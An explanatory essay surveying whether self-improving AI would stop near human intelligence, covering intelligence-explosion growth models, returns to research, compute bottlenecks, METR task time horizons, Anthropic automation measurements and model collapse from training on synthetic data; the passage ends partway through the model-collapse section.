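# Would self-improving AI stop near human intelligence, and how far ahead could it plan?

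## The two claims and how they are connected

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more, though people may still do part of the work. Some researchers expect this loop to carry machines far beyond human ability, possibly within a few years. Sceptics reply with two claims that often appear together. The first, about ability, is that the loop will level off not far above the human level. The second, about foresight, is that the world is too unpredictable for anyone, however intelligent, to plan far ahead, so the effects of advanced AI stay bounded even if events speed up.

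The expectation of runaway growth goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

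A weak form of the loop already exists. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes three ways AI can contribute to its own development. It can write better code and designs for the next generation. It can produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from or look up. Groups of AI systems can also divide work among themselves and put the resources they save into larger groups.

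The most detailed outside study of the loop comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next twelve months, though it said it had no confidence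 in that finding. The doubled pace is some evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but poor evidence about where the loop ends, since growth that later flattens can look just as fast at the start.

### Ceilings, slowdowns and the human level

A ceiling is a level of ability at which growth stops, whereas in a slowdown growth continues at a lower rate. The two are easy to confuse while they are happening. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that if intelligence grew by two per cent a year, it would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Someone living through the first decade of that growth might well take it for a plateau, although it has no ceiling. World population, by contrast, grew quickly but is projected to level off. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, fast enough for one famous model of the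 period to predict an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100.

Even Genewein and colleagues, who consider superintelligence reachable, do not expect explosive growth to last. They write that in finite systems friction typically slows growth long before it runs away, which produces an S-shaped curve. They do not know at what height the curve for AI would bend. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find and that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect sustained acceleration. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that they would stop there.

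Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with roughly the ability of a median individual on most cognitive tasks. This is the most useful sense of "human level" in the debate about ceilings, but it is a rough one. Present models already exceed people at many things and fail at others, so the first AGI under this definition would be superhuman in many respects from the start.

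They set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, perhaps ten times faster or more. The date matters because experts with enough time and modern tools might otherwise build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

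The gap between an average person and a research field of that size is wide. A system as good as a human expert at everything would fall within it, and so would one that matched a company of a thousand people. The claim about ability is therefore ambiguous until its defenders say whose ability they mean. Even if every individual AI system stopped at the level of a median person, developers could run millions of copies, each much faster than a human. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI. They call a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives and organisations of AI systems. However, copies of one model may gain less from working together than people do. Human organisations benefit from the diversity of their members, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical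 language models can benefit in this way.

### Foresight, ability and effects

The claim about foresight involves two different lengths of time. The predictability horizon of a system is how far ahead anyone can forecast it more accurately than by using its long-run averages. A weather forecast for three days from now is more accurate than the seasonal average, but a forecast for a particular day next year is not. The planning horizon is how far ahead it is useful to work out one's actions in detail. A couple can book a hall for their wedding a year in advance because the booking does not depend on the weather, but they lose little by waiting until the last few days to decide whether to serve dinner in the garden. A fixed plan would have committed them to the garden a year earlier. Instead they are replanning, which means acting, observing the result and revising the plan. Replanning lets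 people pursue distant goals without having to forecast far ahead.

Better data or more careful thought could remove some forecast error. The rest is irreducible uncertainty, which no attainable increase in intelligence, data or computation could remove. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would face it too, because incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision limit what any system can predict or control. Both sides can therefore agree that such uncertainty exists, but they disagree about how much of it there is and how close people already come to the best possible forecast.

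How far ahead an AI can predict affects how much it gains from becoming more intelligent, because intelligence is useful partly for working out the consequences of an action before taking it. If nobody can do better than guess what will happen beyond a certain date, a system that can think through a thousand times as many possibilities gains nothing from doing so past that date, so making it even more intelligent is less useful.

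That reasoning applies only to abilities that depend on forecasting. Checking a proof does not require predicting the future, and a test can show whether a new training program is faster. Much of AI research is work of this kind, so AI could keep improving itself even if its foresight about politics or markets did not improve. But it may take a long time to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, so a researcher, human or artificial, has to rely on a forecast when choosing one.

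A bound on effects is also different from a bound on ability. In their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people can keep capability from turning into power. Part of their case rests on irreducible uncertainty. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because human performance in both areas is already close to the limit. If they are right, an AI could surpass every engineer and still forecast elections no better than a good team of people.

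The reverse combination is also possible. Individual systems might stop at the human level, but millions of fast copies could still change an economy a good deal without making any long-range forecasts. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Long tasks and long plans

METR publishes a widely quoted measure whose name invites confusion with the planning horizon. The task time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified notation, the agent's chance p of completing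 a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

METR publishes its figures on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

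The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems, which takes persistence and a good memory for what one has already tried. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of the horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Hardly any of this requires foresight about the world, because the agent is replanning in a stable setting. The code doesn't change on its own, no competitor interferes, and the agent can run a test whenever it needs to know whether a change has helped. By contrast, a school-leaver who decides in an afternoon to study medicine has made a plan that reaches decades ahead, and the time spent deciding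 doesn't indicate how well the plan will turn out.

METR's figures have reached the limit of what its original tasks can measure. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a newer METR assessment, followed on 20 November. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long-range planner needs this sort of judgement, which a long horizon on coding tasks does not guarantee.

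The time horizon is also hard to interpret as a measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks are too tidy. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, which show far shorter horizons on messy research work than the benchmark suggests. If Naam is right, extrapolations from METR's chart overstate how soon AI could take over long research projects. But even a horizon corrected in his way would measure length of work, so it would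 not show how far ahead any machine can usefully plan.

### Who holds what, and two tests

Those who argue for limits dispute different claims. Anderson in 2010 and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence in 2016 argued that limits on prediction also limit intelligence, and Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts argues from chaos theory that AI has limits. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question how much advantage a better long-range planner would have over people with AI tools of their own. Thorstad doubts the predicted growth in intelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt its predicted effects. Good, Genewein and colleagues, and Kaj Sotala (2016) think there is ample room above the human level. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala replied to Anderson and Lawrence that limits to prediction are real but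 do not show that humans are anywhere near them.

Sotala's reply and Thorstad's arithmetic each raise a question that any argument for a ceiling has to answer. The first is whether the proposed mechanism stops growth or only slows it. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, progress slows, but it need not end while somebody can still supply the resources for the next one.

An argument that AI would stop improving near the human level, rather than far above it, needs a mechanism that involves people. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the energy cost of computation among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, but these have no particular connection with the capacity of a human brain. Machines might learn mainly from human work and inherit its limits, or people might already perform about as well as a task allows. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the latter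 is true of political forecasting and of persuading people to act against their own interests. That would put a ceiling near the human level on those two tasks, but would not show that other tasks have one.

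## How strongly AI research feeds back on itself

Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up, slows down or stops depends on how much each gain in capability helps with the next one. Researchers usually study this with a model from the economics of growth. They let A stand for the capability of AI systems and write the speed of improvement as

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace and r, the returns exponent, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

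### The growth equation

The philosopher Toby Ord derives this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones had human researchers in mind:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate in this model keeps falling. Jones attributed sustained growth to a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

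AI changes the model because software can do the research. Suppose an AI system is as good a researcher as a person, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. A company with a fixed stock of computing power C then has an AI workforce proportional to C times A, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and so r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas. Ord points out that this is really a model of growing AI labour, since A measures efficiency and not intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

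Small differences in r have little effect at first but a very large effect in the long run. The table shows A for three exponents, with k equal to 1 a year and A starting at 1.

| Returns exponent | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.5 | about 100 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 20 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.3 | 3.3 | about 2,150 | no finite value |

If the exponent is 1.3, A passes every finite value within 3.3 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. If the exponent is 0.7, A's percentage growth rate falls to a quarter of its original level in ten years, but by then A is a hundred times larger and still rising.

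Growth continues even with a much lower exponent. If r is −1, doubling A halves the speed of improvement, yet A still rises with the square root of time and eventually passes any level one cares to name. Diminishing returns of this kind slow growth without ending it. A ceiling requires dA/dt to fall to zero at some finite A, so the equation needs another term that pulls the other way. The simplest example is logistic growth:

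dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small, the subtracted term has little effect and growth looks exponential. Growth stops when A reaches K, where the two terms are equal. Ord suggests that such a term might represent the approach to an optimum, or the difficulty of running an ever larger and more complicated system. That difficulty could stop growth well short of any optimum.

The letter r has a second meaning in this literature. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a closely related measure, in which the returns are 1 if twice as many researchers make the software twice as efficient, and 2 if they make it four times as efficient. In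 Jones's notation this quantity is λ/β, and "returns ratio" is a clearer name for it. The returns ratio and the returns exponent both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Most published estimates are of the ratio.

### How long one round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous and every small gain immediately feeds back into research. But developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. The time this takes is the generation time, and Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

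If each round takes six months, only twenty rounds fit into ten years. Twenty finite gains add up to a finite total, so A is still finite at the end of the decade. For A to pass every finite value by some date, there would have to be infinitely many rounds before then. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how that might happen if AI systems took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

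The generation time also has to fall quickly enough. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and A never diverges. Ord proves that A diverges only if the durations of all the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The gains can shrink from round to round, as long as they don't shrink too fast. A singularity therefore depends much more on how long the rounds take than on how much each one achieves.

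Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better main training process takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. The divergence at 3.3 years in the table therefore comes from the continuous equation, and a real research programme is unlikely to show it.

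A minimum generation time does not cap A, however. If each round doubled A and took a month, A would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord thinks it plausible that A would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI took over more of the work and the rounds got shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once they could not get any shorter, and level off only when A approached whatever limit applies. Progress could become dangerously fast without any of this. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

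*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) also finds that cycle length limits the speed of the process. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, similar to the one used for diseases, that compares how much a small improvement in AI adds to later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In his basic model, extra computing power or staff can speed up progress without changing the number, and the effect of an improvement cannot multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect would take nearly two years to double, whatever the developer's budget. Burtsev also shows that laboratories that learn from one another can push the whole industry above 1 even if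 none of them would exceed 1 alone.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The case for expecting a low exponent rests largely on the history of research. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

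Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad does not think that artificial researchers would escape this pattern, because fishing-out "is a feature of problems, not agents". Human research slows down partly because there is more and more knowledge to master, and he grants that machines would be better at mastering it. But any sensible researcher makes the easier discoveries first, and even mildly diminishing returns add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

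The figures for Moore's law show only mild diminishing returns. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little more than four doublings, so the returns ratio was around 5. To keep the pace steady, each doubling of the transistor count needed only about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, each doubling would have supplied twice as much labour, so diminishing returns would not have prevented acceleration. The agricultural figures support Thorstad's argument better, because a large increase in effort there did not even keep growth steady. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the research workforce grows, and this differs a good deal between fields.

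An AI workforce could grow very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, greater investment and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run about ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Even if investment stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so a billion-dollar workload would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy eighteen times as much AI labour after little more than two years, whereas the semiconductor industry took four decades to expand its research effort by as much. But these trends come partly from hardware and human research, so they do not measure how much AI would achieve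 by improving itself alone. A faster workforce also uses up the easy ideas faster.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that Jones's model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so less gets done on each. Research accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because extra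 progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. This argument depends on the scale of measurement. Ord points out that a chess player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Switching between a measure and its logarithm changes the shape of the curve but cannot create or remove a singularity, because neither can become infinite without the other. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so "linear" progress on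 a particular scale is weak evidence for or against an explosion. Thorstad is still reasonable to demand that those who claim machines have become millions of times more intelligent say what that would enable the machines to do.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If the number of researchers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. How serious this would be depends on how easily extra labour can replace computing power.

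Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is greater than 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is less than 1, they are complements, and the scarcer of the two limits what anyone can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort F:

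F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to F = 2KL/(K + L). With one unit of each input, output F is 1. If compute stays at one unit, ten units of labour raise F to 1.8 and a hundred raise it to 1.98, but no amount of labour can raise it above 2. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.8, unlimited labour multiplies output by 16, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

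The condition for an explosion also depends on the elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is greater than 1, this condition is the usual one, that λ exceeds β. If σ is less than 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as AI advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion. But the limit on research effort does not cap capability. With effort at its maximum, the growth equation still holds with an exponent of 1 − β, so if β is 0.5, capability grows with the square of time.

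To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. A large increase suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models, since a finding from a small model may be of little help with a large one. The largest models grew enormously over the same years, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour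 achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts units of compute or experiments near the scale of the largest models.

The data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, cannot settle which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that if the proportion changed much, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

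Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. This reply holds if researchers can go on learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if developers use every efficiency gain to make their largest models more powerful. In that case, experiments near the frontier also need more effective compute, and the number a laboratory can run stays the same. AI researchers might avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments. If they could draw reliable conclusions from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, they could do a thousand times as many.

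One version of the bottleneck would put a real ceiling on capability. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent algorithmic progress has mostly helped at large scales. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing unless T also rises. If T stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, but adding compute raises that ceiling. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation for the evidence, which is that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were building larger models and had no reason to look for others.

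### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues have also tried to calculate whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They then multiply three numbers: how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each per cent of growth in research effort, how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient, and how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

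Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency grows as fast as research effort, a ratio of 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, based on how index scores rise with training compute. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point, and reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong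 enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

The inputs are so uncertain that this verdict could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. The estimates of efficiency growth that they cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. If efficiency grows tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and the observed 9 per cent would exceed it. If efficiency grows less than threefold, the threshold rises above 15 per cent. Research effort may be more than tripling, which would also raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

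Tadepalli compares his own estimate of the returns ratio for efficiency with earlier ones, including one that Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess. A ratio above 1 would be enough for acceleration if AI could already do all the research and computing power for experiments were no obstacle.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | efficiency of language models |
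| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | several areas of software |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the evidence does not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho and Whitfill blame the lack of agreement on flawed data and models, and want researchers to run experiments to settle the question.

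For capability, Tadepalli obtains a higher ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He derives it from METR's task time horizon, assuming that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. METR's tasks are much tidier than most research, as Naam has complained, so this figure may well be too high. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations produced self-sustaining acceleration. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it does not cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated. Its most useful result is probably that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent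 of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Developers could reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing better data on efficiency progress.

They have published other measurements instead. Anthropic's index of research automation, as Tadepalli describes it, divides the company's work on models into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026. The company made the ratings itself and has released neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the result. The share of work that AI leads also does not measure how much AI speeds up research. Automating a quarter of the work shortens the whole by at most a quarter if the rest takes as long as before.

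Other figures suggest that AI does help researchers, but unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff. They also report Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

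This unevenness could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might rapidly improve the parts of model development where a program can check the result, and progress would then slow because other parts had not kept up. Some of the easily checked parts also have limited room to improve. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, its speed can at most double. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic concerned well-defined tasks, so it may reflect such a spurt. Progress on these tasks could also help with harder ones, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

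Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

Better measurements would not fully settle the matter, because they show the strength of the loop only at levels of capability that AI has already reached. Thorstad uses this point against the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea of an explosion partly by noting how much Alan Turing's talent achieved in the early days of computing. High returns at one moment do not show that returns stay high. Sceptics who rely on today's weak feedback face the same problem, since a loop that is below the threshold now may cross it later. Ord concludes that returns above 1 over some range are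 evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but that neither is proof without strong assumptions about how returns change beyond that range.

### The missing human level

None of these equations contains a term for the human level. In dA/dt = kA^r, the same rule governs growth before and after A passes the ability of a median person or of a large organisation of experts. Burtsev states explicitly that the start of self-amplification depends on the structure of the research process and need not coincide with any particular level of capability. His simulations do include an upper limit, and progress gets harder as AI approaches it, but that limit belongs to a particular research paradigm, and a major scientific advance could move it. He places AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at four-fifths of the distance, but he describes both positions as illustrative,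 and the model would work just as well with different ones.

Some of the equations include people as a supply of labour. In Tadepalli's model, research slows if the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, because the fixed number of human researchers then holds back the rest of the work. This limits the speed of progress, but the resulting systems could still surpass human ability.

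Self-improving AI would stop near human intelligence only if something blocked further progress at about the point where machines match people. Diminishing returns and a shortage of chips give no reason to expect a stop at that point, because neither depends on how intelligent humans are. A shortage of human-made training data, or of people able to judge a machine's work, might stop progress there.

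## Whether learning from people stops machines near the human level

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then have people compare the model's answers and train it to produce the kind that people prefer. The model therefore gets its examples, concepts and standard of a good answer from people. If it could never surpass the people it learns from, that would be a reason to expect progress to stop near the human level in particular.

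Even so, the stopping point would be well above the median person's ability. The training text includes the work of specialists in every field, so a perfect imitator could write both about heart surgery like a surgeon and about tax law like a tax lawyer, which hardly any person can do.

Imitators can also outperform the people they imitate. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and the model played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move a particular player would choose. Many individual errors cancelled out when the researchers made the model play its most probable move instead of sampling from the whole range. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety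 in the games. Averaging also cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes, so it takes a model only a limited way beyond the people it imitates.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Human text is also in limited supply. Genewein and colleagues write that models are growing faster than the stock of new text to learn from, and cite an estimate that developers could run out within this decade. Developers could make up the shortfall by training new models on text written by older ones, but models tend to get worse if each generation simply copies the last.

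Developers start this process by training a model on human text and having it write a new collection of the same size. They train a second model on that collection, have it write another, and so on. Every collection is a finite sample, so it leaves out some of the rarer things the model could have written. The next model is not trained on those things and cannot reproduce them in its own collection.

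*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2, and reweights the die to match those ten rolls, so a 2 can never come up again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73 per cent of the time. Further rounds of rolling and reweighting can remove more faces but never restore one, so eventually only one face is left.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed the same effect in a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by its predecessor. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles.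 When they mixed in a random tenth of the originals at every round, performance fell only slightly. The text also went off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about translation into more than 100 languages.

This result, which attracted a lot of attention as a possible limit on AI, depends on developers throwing away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data, which is more realistic. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. At each round they either replaced the old stories with new ones from the latest model or added the new ones to the old. Replacing the stories made the models worse each round, but when the stories accumulated, the error on test stories stayed level or fell.

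They explained the difference with a simple linear model in which each generation fits noisy data from the one before. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, round number i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first round, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error, the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. They also considered an intermediate case where the collection grows every round but contains only synthetic data. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the error after one round.

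| Rounds | Old data replaced | Growing, but all synthetic | Old data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

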